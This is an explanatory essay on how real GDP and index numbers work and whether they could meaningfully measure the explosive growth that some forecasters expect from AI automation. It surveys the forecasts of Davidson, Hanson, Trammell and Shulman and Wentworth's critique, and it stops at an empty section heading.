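# Whether GDP could still describe an economy that automation made grow many times faster

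## What real GDP measures and what fast-growth forecasts claim

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Economists measure how fast an economy expands mainly by the growth of real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for changing prices. In rich countries that rate has long been a few per cent a year. Some forecasters expect machines that can do most or all human work to raise it tenfold or more. Some critics reply that an economy changed that much would produce things so different from today's that GDP could no longer describe it.

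### GDP and its parts

Governments began compiling such totals between the two world wars. During the Great Depression, US officials had only scattered figures on the economy, so the Department of Commerce commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. The Senate received the first results in 1934. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US accounts today and explains its methods in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019).

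The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. Tyres sold to a carmaker are an intermediate good, because their value is included in the price of the finished car. BEA therefore counts the car but not the tyres or the rubber that went into them. Adding up every sale would give a far larger total. In 2007 the gross output of all US industries was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion. Whether a good is final can depend on who buys it. Eggs are intermediate when a bakery buys them but final when a family does, even if the family bakes a cake with them.

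Final spending has four parts, which BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) writes as C + I + G + NX. Consumption (C) is what households buy, such as groceries, clothing, phone service and health care. Investment (I) is spending on new things that will be used in production for more than a year, such as buildings, machines and software, plus additions to unsold stock and purchases of new homes. A car is therefore consumption if a family buys it and investment if a taxi firm does. Buying shares does not count as investment. Government spending (G) covers schools, roads and defence, much of which has no market price, so BEA values it at what it costs to provide. Net exports (NX) are exports minus imports, which cancel out for the world as a whole, so GWP is the sum of the other three parts.

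Every dollar a buyer spends is also income to somebody, so statisticians can reach the same total by adding up wages, profits and other incomes, or by adding up the value each industry contributes. Whichever method it uses, BEA leaves out unpaid housework, home repairs and care of one's own family. It includes an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay if they were tenants, because otherwise GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the home they were renting.

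### From spending to quantities

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises when prices rise even if output does not. Real GDP is meant to remove the price changes and keep only the changes in quantity. This is easy with a single good. If people buy 10 apples one year and 20 the next, the quantity has doubled, whatever happened to the price. With two goods it is harder, because adding apples to oranges requires deciding how much weight to give each. An index number combines many changing quantities or prices into a single number by giving each a weight.

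BEA illustrates the choice with a small fruit market.

| | Apples | Oranges | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 at $0.20 | 30 at $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Year 2 | 20 at $0.25 | 20 at $0.20 | $9.00 |

Nominal spending has risen by 80%. A fixed-price index measures the real change by valuing both years' fruit at the prices of one chosen year, the base year. At year 1 prices, the second year's fruit would cost $6.00, so real output has grown by 20%. At year 2 prices, the first year's fruit would have cost $8.50 and the second year's cost $9.00, so real output has grown by only about 6%. Measured growth therefore depends on the base year, even with two kinds of fruit and one year between them.

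With chain-weighting, statisticians measure growth over short steps, using up-to-date weights for each, and then multiply the steps together, so the result doesn't depend on the prices of a single distant year. BEA's version uses the geometric mean of the two fixed-price growth ratios for each pair of neighbouring years. In the fruit market, that is the square root of 1.200 × 1.059, or 1.127, which means growth of 12.7%. If output grew by a further 5% in year 3, the chained index would be 1.127 × 1.05, about 18% above its starting point.

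BEA made chaining its main method in 1996. Before then, it used a fixed-price index and moved the base year forward about every five years, and each move changed the growth rates it had already published. A drawback of chaining is that the real values of GDP's components no longer add up to real GDP.

Over a very short step the calculation reduces to a simple formula. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, sets it out for consumption goods in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026):

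$$g_t = \sum_i \sigma_{it}\, g_{it}$$

Here $g_t$ is real growth at time $t$, $g_{it}$ is the growth in the quantity of good $i$, and $\sigma_{it}$ is that good's spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. For example:

- A good takes 20% of all spending, and its quantity grows by 1%.
- It adds 0.20 × 1% = 0.2% to real growth.

The fruit market gives a rougher check because its single step is so large. In year 1, apples took 40% of spending and oranges 60%. Apples then grew by 100% while oranges shrank by a third. Weighting these changes by the year 1 shares gives 40% minus 20%, or 20% growth, which matches the fixed-price index with year 1 as its base. By year 2, apples' share had risen to 56%. Because shares change like this, a chained index has to update them at every step.

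If a good takes a thousandth of all spending, a 30% rise in its quantity over a year adds only 0.03 percentage points to real growth. Even very rapid progress in a good that has become nearly free therefore adds little to growth. For the whole economy to grow by 30%, the quantities of the goods people buy must rise by 30% on average, weighted by how much people spend on each.

In practice, statisticians usually estimate quantities by dividing the amount people spent by a price index. If spending on some category is $14 and its prices have risen by 12% since the reference year, BEA records a quantity of $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. It also treats an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity, so a better computer at the same price counts as more computer. The accuracy of real GDP therefore depends on the price indexes, and a new good has no earlier price to include in them.

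### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth rates that look similar can produce economies of very different sizes, because growth compounds. Doubling time, the time an economy takes to double in size at a given rate, is a more intuitive measure. For an annual growth rate $g$, it equals $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times |
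| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after one year.

Recent growth rates are at the top of that table. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, but it was adopting technology that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do.

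### What the forecasts say

Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson takes this possibility seriously mainly because machines able to replace workers would let output be turned into more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson gives a probability of about 30% to GWP per person growing at that pace for more than ten years, starting before 2100, but says the estimate might have been 15% or 60% on a different day. Davidson gives a slightly higher probability, about 40%, to growth falling to the bottom of its recent range or below it.

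In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, explained the related term "transformative AI" as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Cotra defined it more precisely as software that makes growth ten times faster. Davidson translates that into GWP growth of roughly 20–30% a year.

The threshold is a matter of convention. In an interview on the podcast *The Inside View*, Trammell noted that growth in output per person rose twentyfold, from perhaps 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 2% after it. Another twentyfold increase would put the threshold at 40%. Trammell thought this too demanding, since a world growing at 39% would also feel wild, and preferred a threshold somewhere around 12% or 15%.

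*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful definition of explosive growth. Real gross world product in some year must exceed 130% of its highest value in all previous years, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count by itself. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as the figures that statistical agencies would produce under conditions at least as favourable as those in today's leading economies, provided the agencies included new kinds of products and took measurements often enough. Their forecast is therefore about an official statistic, and any defect in the statistic is also a defect in the forecast. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

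Some estimates go far beyond 30%. Trammell considers full automation, in which machines can do every task in production, including making more machines. Growth would then depend on how fast the machines could copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, doubling roughly every 20 days, and Trammell sees no reason why machines should be slower. On that basis, the "natural central case" is a growth rate around one million to ten million times today's.

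This figure is very uncertain. Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently keeps growth under full automation below ten times today's rate. Otherwise, Trammell's middle 50% of outcomes for the peak growth rate runs from one to twelve orders of magnitude above today's rate, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a peak below tenfold. The total chance of a peak below ten times today's rate is therefore 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2, which makes tenfold the median forecast.

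Most economists do not expect such fast growth. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual baseline forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. Even in a scenario where AI systems surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts forecast growth of only about 4%. According to the survey team's summary, some of the economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

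Part of this gap comes from different assumptions about the technology. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare published forecasts that range from marginal effects to explosive growth. They find that the high forecasts assume AI that can do almost any intellectual task and improve itself, while the low ones consider only the abilities of recent models and expect slow adoption. But the survey's rapid scenario also assumes very capable machines, and its experts still forecast growth near 4%, so assumptions about capability cannot explain the whole gap.

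### Three separate questions

People who argue about GDP and automation often conflate three questions: whether GDP is well defined, whether it tracks what people care about, and whether the forecast of great change is true.

Chain-weighted growth is not always well defined, because measured growth between two states of the economy can depend on the route taken between them. Trammell points out that this path dependence is sure to vanish only if everyone has the same homothetic tastes, meaning that they divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. In reality, the very poor spend a far larger share of their budgets on food than billionaires do. A fixed-price index avoids path dependence, but its results depend on the base year.

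A number can be well defined and still be a poor guide to how well people live, as the world's annual steel tonnage would be. GDP omits leisure, unpaid care and most of what people get from free software, though statisticians could in principle estimate the value of these things and add them. Trammell counts such omissions as "mere measurement issues" because correcting them would not remove the path dependence.

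Whether automation will transform production depends on machines, resources and regulation, not on accounting conventions. Showing that GDP would be ambiguous in 2060 gives no reason to expect the world of 2060 to resemble ours. Forecasters may also be right about the machines but wrong about the 30% growth, if GDP responds to the change in an unexpected way. Trammell takes this possibility seriously and calls it "absurd" to read modest GDP growth in such a world as proof that little had happened.

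The main views on GDP's usefulness in a very fast-growing economy are these:

- Broad comparisons still hold, because a tenfold acceleration would show on any reasonable yardstick, whatever its imperfections.
- Distant economies are incomparable, because relative prices would change so much that the measured gap between them would depend mostly on whose prices one used.
- New goods separate GDP from technological progress, because people shift their spending to recent inventions that are still scarce and slow to multiply.
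- GDP is the wrong signal to watch, because the developments that matter most could arrive before it moved, or without moving it.
- The accounts need extending, because much of what GDP misses has a value that statisticians could estimate and include.

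## The case that broad comparisons still hold

Those who think a rough measure is good enough for a bold forecast argue that small choices in a price index, which can determine whether output grows by 2.9% or 3.1% next year, should not determine whether it doubles every month. They can grant that relative prices would shift and that two careful statisticians would report different numbers, as long as no reasonable way of adding up output would make so large a change look small.

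### Growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), makes one of the boldest forecasts of this kind. Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. The evidence is 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Hanson took them largely from the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred most of them from population. Hanson expresses output as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

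Each mode is an exponential curve, and the model has to join one curve to the next. Hanson does this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which combines an old mode $x$ with a new mode $y$:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When $a$ equals 1, the two outputs add. A large $a$ keeps the total close to the output of the larger mode, so the economy switches abruptly, while an $a$ near zero makes the change slow. The best fit has $a$ = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming supported each other.

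| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The first row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, not output. Hanson includes it as a reference for what came before people.

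To project the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble one of the three in the table. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing it by those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years output grows by a larger factor than it had in all of human history before then.

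The estimate of a doubling time in weeks depends heavily on the choice of model. A plain sum of four exponential curves fits the data almost as well as the CES model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and its projections for the next doubling time range from 0.05 years to 4 years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. When Hanson fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the sum of curves predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the following century and the CES model predicted a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

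Growth since then has not supported the CES model either. At the crossover in 2020, the model's growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year, but world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The predicted dates for the next transition are even less reliable. Depending on which past mode is used as the guide, it was due in 1976 or 1996, or is due between 2067 and 2120.

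Hanson restated the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using a current doubling time of 15 years. Each new era had grown between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, so another jump of that size would make the economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the older estimate of 6.3 years better. The broad conclusion still holds despite this error, because an economy that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold in a year.

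Hanson later wrote that the magazine's opening was too bold, because his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come, while the published version said he expected it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. This objection is serious because Hanson has only three past speed-ups to draw on, one of them in brain size. But it concerns whether the jump will happen, and it would apply equally if everyone agreed on how to measure output.

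Hanson defines output loosely. The 1998 paper describes world output as a measure of how far population, technology and capital let people get things they value. A passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, printed in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, treats very long-run growth similarly, arguing that it could not continue at the last century's pace for a million years, at least if growth means gains in value to minds like ours. An index of prices and quantities can only approximate that kind of value, but Hanson's forecast requires the approximation to be accurate only to within a few doublings.

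### Machines that make workers

Hanson argues that progress in a single industry could not cause a faster growth mode. Manufacturing makes up less than 10% of US GDP, so even a very large fall in its costs would change the total only a little. But a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything, because wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* adds that factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months. But people take far longer to raise and train, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) describes how this limit would disappear in an economy of "ems", or computer emulations of human brains, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

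The effect on growth follows from simple algebra. Suppose first that the number of workers is fixed and that capital earns a third of all income. In a standard growth model, doubling the machines then raises output by only about 26%, the cube root of 2. Output per machine falls with every doubling, and so does the reward for building another. If machines can do all the work, however, doubling the machines doubles output. Output $Y$ is then proportional to capital $K$:

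$$Y = AK$$

Here $A$ is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. If society reinvests a share $s$ of output, capital grows by $sY$, which equals $sAK$. Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = sA$$

Growth can continue at this rate because $A$ does not fall as capital accumulates. Economists call this an AK model. If capital wears out at rate $\delta$, growth is $sA - \delta$.

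A rough calculation shows how high the return on capital would have to be for such a forecast to come true. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimates that in 1995 the world devoted 34% of its capital to making more capital, with a return of 10% a year after wear and tear. Multiplying the two gives 3.4%, which matches 2.0% growth in consumption per person plus 1.4% growth in population. If the reinvested share rose to one half, growth of 30% a year would need a return of about 52%, and doubling every month would need each machine to earn back its cost in about 22 days.

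In that paper Hanson doubted that any single technology could raise returns so widely. Production also needs land, energy, raw materials and regulatory approval, and whichever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. The later argument about machine labour addresses this doubt, since nearly every task requires labour.

Davidson adds improving technology to the model. More machine workers would also mean more research, which raises $A$ as well as $K$, so growth would speed up instead of holding steady. On this account, a similar feedback loop operated until about 1880, when more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that could replace workers would restore it. In many of the models, even imperfect replacements would be enough, as long as some quantity of capital, perhaps a very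 large one, can take the place of any worker.

Davidson uses GWP rather than GWP per person because the forecast is about total output and because the long record of total output fits the feedback models better, although output per person has accelerated too. Growth in total output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone who had ruled out growth rates higher than any already observed would have been wrong more than once. Davidson's reasons for preferring total output are good, but they do not show that either series would remain a useful measure after a large change in prices.

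The AK model cannot show that either, because it contains only one kind of output. Its $Y$ can be eaten, saved or turned into machines, so the index problem of how to weigh different goods against each other never arises. In Hanson's singularity paper, a return counts as "real" only if an extra unit of capital always produces the same amount, value or utility of products that people like. So although the model explains why a machine economy might grow quickly, its growth rate $sA$ is meaningful only if the index problem has already been solved.

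### Counting energy and machines

One way to compare economies without relying on prices is to count physical things. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, does this in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview about artificial general intelligence, or software that could do any mental work people do. Humanity uses about 10¹³ watts of power, while sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would provide roughly a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share could power 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

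Shulman then considers how quickly the value of a machine's work could cover the price of another machine. A leading AI chip at the time of the interview cost about $30,000 and had, on Shulman's estimate, roughly the computing power of a human brain. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours. Chip production could not expand at that pace without higher prices, because chip factories are expensive. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. But Shulman thinks a chip's work would be worth so much more than its price that chips would still be worth buying after a large price rise.

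Energy sets another limit on copying. The best solar panels take less than a year to produce as much energy as went into making them, and about two-thirds of a year in sunny places. Shulman expects another tenfold improvement to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. Some living things can already double faster than that, cyanobacteria in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days.

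Larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and human populations grow by about 4% a year at most. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a complex industrial economy might grow slowly for the same reason. Shulman replied that large wild animals reproduce slowly partly because they must spend so much energy finding food, while farm chickens with unlimited feed grow enormous in six weeks. People also need many years to learn, but a computer can copy trained software.

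*The AI industrial explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar approach. It treats how fast physical capital can reproduce itself as the limit on growth once machines have replaced human labour, and estimates that speed from government data on the inputs industries use.

Shulman applies monthly doubling, a 4,096-fold rise each year, to robots spreading to the Moon and the asteroids. Energy use on Earth could rise only about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before it reached Shulman's energy budget for the planet. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times that budget.

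If the economy grew by physical duplication, with twice as many houses, meals, doctors and robots every month, relative quantities would never change. A fixed-price index and a chained one would show the same growth, whatever prices they used, because an average of identical growth rates is that same rate.

Shulman expects growth to be less even. He says in the interview that energy might become a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful while mental labour became millions of times more plentiful. The price of a lawyer's or doctor's time would therefore collapse relative to the price of toast. The remaining question is how much this unevenness could make indexes disagree.

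### How much disagreement the forecast can absorb

If two defensible indexes differed tenfold after a year on the size of an economy that doubles every month, both would still show extraordinary growth. One would show output 4,096 times as large and the other about 410 times as large. A factor of ten equals about 3.3 doublings, so the lower index would record 8.7 doublings in the year instead of 12, which implies a doubling time of 1.4 months instead of one.

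By the same reasoning, even a large error in estimated output would not erase the large jumps in growth rates in Hanson's history. Farming raised output nearly 200-fold, or about 7.6 doublings, over roughly 7,000 years. If that 200-fold estimate were ten times too high, the farming economy would have doubled about every 1,600 years instead of every 909. It would still have grown about 140 times as fast as the hunting economy.

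At 30% growth a year, a tenfold disagreement matters much more, and how much depends on how long the growth lasts:

| Years of growth at 30% | Rise shown by the higher index | Rise shown by the lower index | Yearly growth implied by the lower index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 0.13-fold (a fall) | −87% |
| 10 | 14-fold | 1.4-fold | 3% |
| 25 | about 700-fold | about 70-fold | 19% |
| 50 | about 500,000-fold | about 50,000-fold | 24% |

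After one year, the gap between the two indexes is much larger than the growth. After ten years, the lower index shows growth of about 3% a year, roughly the world economy's current rate. Davidson's forecast also covers ten years, so someone who accepted a tenfold ambiguity could describe that decade as either explosive or normal. Both indexes show extraordinary growth only after a few decades. A forecast holds up despite the ambiguity when total growth is large enough, and a high growth rate helps because it reaches that total sooner.

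Under Shulman's figures, the disagreement could be much larger than the tenfold example. At today's wages, taken as $100 an hour, an artificial brain working every hour of the year would do about $876,000 worth of work. If there were 50,000 such brains for each person alive, their work would be worth about $44 billion per person a year, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. If the price of mental work fell 100,000-fold relative to toast, the same work would be worth about $440,000 per person at the new prices.

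The two valuations differ by a factor of 100,000, but both imply an enormous change. According to David Roodman's Open Philanthropy post on how growth sped up as the economy got larger, world output was $74 trillion in 2019. That is a little under $10,000 per person. Even at the lower valuation, the machines' mental work alone would be worth more than 40 times as much. If the price of that work fell another hundredfold, though, the work would be worth less than half of 2019 output per person, and this calculation would no longer show a transformation.

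Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people often argue against explosive growth without quantifying the limits they describe. It is fair to ask critics of broad GDP comparisons for numbers too. Indexes already disagree, so these critics have to show that the gap between two indexes would be large compared with the growth.

### When the disagreement keeps growing

The examples so far assume that the disagreement stays fixed while the economy grows, and some measurement errors do behave like that. If statisticians leave out unpaid housework and it stays a constant proportion of output, measured growth is unaffected. If they misjudge the value of one new product when it first appears, the level of real GDP is wrong by the same factor in every later year, but growth after that point can still be right.

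Other disagreements are about the growth rate itself, and these have no upper limit. If one index grows at a continuous rate $g_1$ and another at $g_2$, the ratio between them after $t$ years is:

$$e^{(g_1 - g_2)t}$$

Suppose one index doubles every month and another doubles every year. After one year, the first has risen 4,096-fold and the second 2-fold. After two years, the first has risen about 17 million-fold and the second 4-fold. Comparing over a longer period helped when the disagreement between indexes was fixed, but here it makes the disagreement worse.

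Chain-weighted and fixed-price measures of output can diverge widely even in a simple economy. In one example, people always spend 10% of their money on a machine-made good whose quantity grows by 30% a year, and the other 90% on services whose quantity never grows. Chain-weighted growth is 0.10 × 30%, or 3% a year, so real output roughly doubles in 25 years. Over the same period, the quantity of the machine-made good multiplies about 700-fold, so a fixed-price index based on first-year prices rises to 0.10 × 706 + 0.90, or about 71 times its starting level. After 50 years, the same purchases produce a fourfold rise in the chained index and a rise of nearly 50,000-fold in the fixed-price index.

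Physical limits on growth would not make the comparison reliable. Growth within the Earth's energy budget might stop after ten doublings, which would keep the final gap between two indexes finite. But if the second index grew at a tenth of the rate of the first, it would only double while the first doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level.

A forecaster can accept an ever-widening gap between indexes if even the slowest one grows fast. Real growth is a weighted average of the growth rates of individual goods, so it cannot be lower than the slowest of those rates. If the supply of everything people buy grew by at least 20% a year, every index would show growth of at least 20%, however much the indexes differed. Shulman relies on similar reasoning when remarking that even the things that scale up least would scale up a great deal.

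That floor drops to zero if people buy even one thing whose supply cannot grow, and growth then depends on how much they spend on it. *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, another post on LessWrong, argues that real GDP already mostly tracks goods that have not been revolutionised, because goods that become very cheap get almost no weight. Trammell argues that when tastes differ or change with income, GDP can become completely disconnected from prosperity across different paths of technology. If either argument holds for an automated economy, indexes would disagree more as the economy grew, and a forecast of larger growth would be no more reliable than a forecast of smaller growth.

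## The case that changing prices make distant economies incomparable

An index uses relative prices to add unlike goods together, and a large change in technology changes those prices. If the prices before and after the change give very different measures of growth, it is not obvious that either is right. John Wentworth's widely read *What do GDP growth curves really mean* makes a version of this argument using an imaginary economy that produces only apples and brass.

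### Apples and brass

In Wentworth's example, somebody discovers a much better way to make brass. The price of brass falls to a tenth of what it was, and people buy five times as much. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| | Apples | Brass | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 3 at $1 | 3 at $1 | $6.00 |
| Year 1 | 3 at $1 | 15 at $0.10 | $4.50 |

At year 0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year 1 prices, it grows only 1.36-fold, from $3.30 to $4.50. BEA uses the geometric mean of these two growth factors, known as the Fisher index, which is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02.

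The two fixed-price results differ because brass has become cheap. The 12 extra units of brass are worth $12 at the old price, twice the value of the whole original economy, but $1.20 at the new price.

Wentworth uses the example to explain why US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth's desk held a laptop, a smartphone and noise-cancelling earbuds, and Wentworth guesses that the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. At 1960 prices, output should therefore have grown by a factor of hundreds, but statisticians use recent prices. If transistors have become a trillion times cheaper, as Wentworth supposes, all the transistors of 1960 are worth almost nothing at today's prices, and a huge increase in their number adds little to growth.

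Wentworth infers that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. If so, the smoothness of the GDP curve is poor evidence that technology advances smoothly. Wentworth argues that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at the prices that followed the jump, and some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would be no easier to produce than before. The same reasoning could explain why growth has slowed in recent decades. Between the 1830s and the 1960s, nearly every industry improved quickly, including housebuilding, which gained standardised lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing. Since then, rapid progress has been mostly confined to information technology.

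The apples-and-brass economy does not itself show smooth growth, however. Even the lower figure is 36% in one year, which would count as explosive. There is a simple limit on how much growth the new prices can hide. Let $s$ be the share of year 1 spending that goes to the good that became cheap, and suppose the quantity of everything else stays the same. Growth at year 1 prices then cannot exceed

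$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

because the unchanged goods alone make up $1-s$ of the new total, and the old economy already had them. Brass ends with a third of all spending, so the ceiling is 1.5-fold. If it had ended with 2%, the ceiling would have been about 1.02-fold, however much brass people bought. A smooth curve therefore requires more than a few goods that stay scarce. People must also spend nearly all their money on them after the jump.

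### Why the United States stopped using one year's prices

Wentworth acknowledges that BEA gave up fixed prices for chain-weighting in 1996, but thinks the lesson is much the same. The reasons for the switch provide real evidence of how far base years can disagree. Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated the growth of US output in 1998 using the prices of four different years. The results are in Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*:

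| Base year for prices | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US economic growth passed the 30% threshold for explosive growth in 1998. Nobody living through that year would have called growth explosive, and chain-weighted GDP grew by a brisk but not extraordinary 3.8% a year between 1996 and 1998.

Computers explain much of the difference. In the mid-1980s BEA adopted a "hedonic" method for them, which adjusts prices for features such as speed and memory, and found that the price of computing power had fallen enormously. A base year before those falls gives each unit of computing a very high value. More generally, goods that become relatively cheap tend to grow fastest in quantity, so an old base year gives the fastest-growing goods too much weight. Economists call this substitution bias. It gets worse every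 year because the fastest-growing goods make up a rising share of output valued at the old prices.

Whelan's figures probably understate the effect because they use broader categories of goods than BEA's calculations. At 1992 prices, Whelan found growth of 5.5% in 1998, while BEA's unpublished estimate was 6.6%.

Moving the base year forward makes the latest figures more accurate but the older ones less accurate. Landefeld and Parker point out in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* that in simple textbook examples a new base year can turn growth into decline. Suppose the number of apples doubles from 10 to 20 while the amount of brass halves from 10 to 5. If both cost $1 in the base year, output rises by a quarter, from $20 to $25. If the base year is changed to one in which apples cost $0.20 and brass costs $1, output falls by a quarter, from $12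 to $9.

Whelan also questions what it means to value output at old prices. The computing power that Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at the prices of several years earlier, but they bought so much of it only because those prices had collapsed. A chained index avoids this odd comparison.

Chaining does not solve every problem with distant prices. BEA also publishes "chained dollars", which express each year's output relative to the price level of one reference year. They can misrepresent the composition of output in years far from the reference year. In Landefeld and Parker's analysis of the 1954 to 1957 expansion, business equipment appeared to contribute 6.2% of GDP growth with 1992 as the reference year, but 10.1% with 1955. For the same reason, a statement that robots made up half of real output in some distant year would be less reliable than a figure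 for their share of spending in that year.

Chaining also weakens Wentworth's inference. A chained index weights each good by its share of spending, so a fall in price need not reduce a good's weight if people buy more of it. Suppose people had bought ten times as much brass when its price fell to a tenth. Brass would still have taken half of all spending, and if that share had held throughout the change, chaining over very short steps would have shown growth by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.16. On the same assumption, a trillionfold increase in brass would raise real output a millionfold.

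In Wentworth's version, brass falls from a half to a third of spending. If its price and quantity had changed smoothly, with each 1% price cut raising purchases by the same percentage, calculating growth in very short steps would have given about 1.95-fold growth. Wentworth accepts that chained GDP responds to a boom in one sector for a few years, until its prices have dropped far enough. But the response ends because the sector's share of spending falls, and that fall depends on how much more of the product people want as it gets cheaper.

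### What prices reveal over a short step

The most careful reply to Wentworth was a comment under the post, probably by Ege Erdil, who later wrote with Besiroglu. A review under *What do GDP growth curves really mean*attests to this indirectly, since it names Erdil among those who commented on the mathematics. The commenter argued that real GDP is the right measure over short periods because prices reveal how much people value a little more of each good.

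The argument needs the idea of marginal utility, the extra benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good. Let $u$ be a person's utility, a number that is higher when the person is better off, and let $c_k$ be the quantity of good $k$. A shopper who can buy as much or as little as they like will keep adjusting until each good's marginal utility is proportional to its price. Otherwise the shopper could gain by spending a dollar less on one good and a dollar more on another. If good 1 serves as the unit of account, so that $p_k$ is the price of good $k$ in units of good 1 and $u_1$ is the marginal utility of good 1, then:

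$$\frac{du/dt}{u_1} = \sum_k p_k \frac{dc_k}{dt}$$

The right-hand side is the change in real output at current prices. The left-hand side is the improvement in the person's life, measured as the amount of good 1 that would have improved it equally. The two are equal as long as the step is short enough for marginal utilities to stay nearly constant.

On this account, a good loses weight in GDP only when people have little use for more of it, and in that case it should lose weight. The commenter gave the example of keeping a spacecraft on Mars, the cost of which might fall a billionfold without bringing people anything like a billionfold benefit. Valuing a fleet of such spacecraft at today's cost would therefore greatly exaggerate the gain.

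Wentworth answered that consumer benefit was irrelevant. Wentworth used "revolution" to mean a large fall in the cost of production, and claimed that nobody could tell from the GDP curve whether one had happened. The commenter replied that this is false for goods whose sales rise as fast as their prices fall, like the brass that keeps half of all spending. The claim still holds in a narrower form that Wentworth also stated, which applies at least when the price falls more than consumption rises. A good's share of spending shrinks under exactly that condition, provided that total spending stays the same.

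A price reflects only the value of the next unit. The first thousand smartphones were worth far more to their buyers than the latest thousand, but today's price reflects only the value of the latest. Chaining, which measures growth in short steps using the prices of each period, partly solves this because it counts the early units at their early, high prices. It is harder to know whether hundreds of these steps, each correct, combine to give a correct comparison between the first year and the last.

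### When the short steps add up

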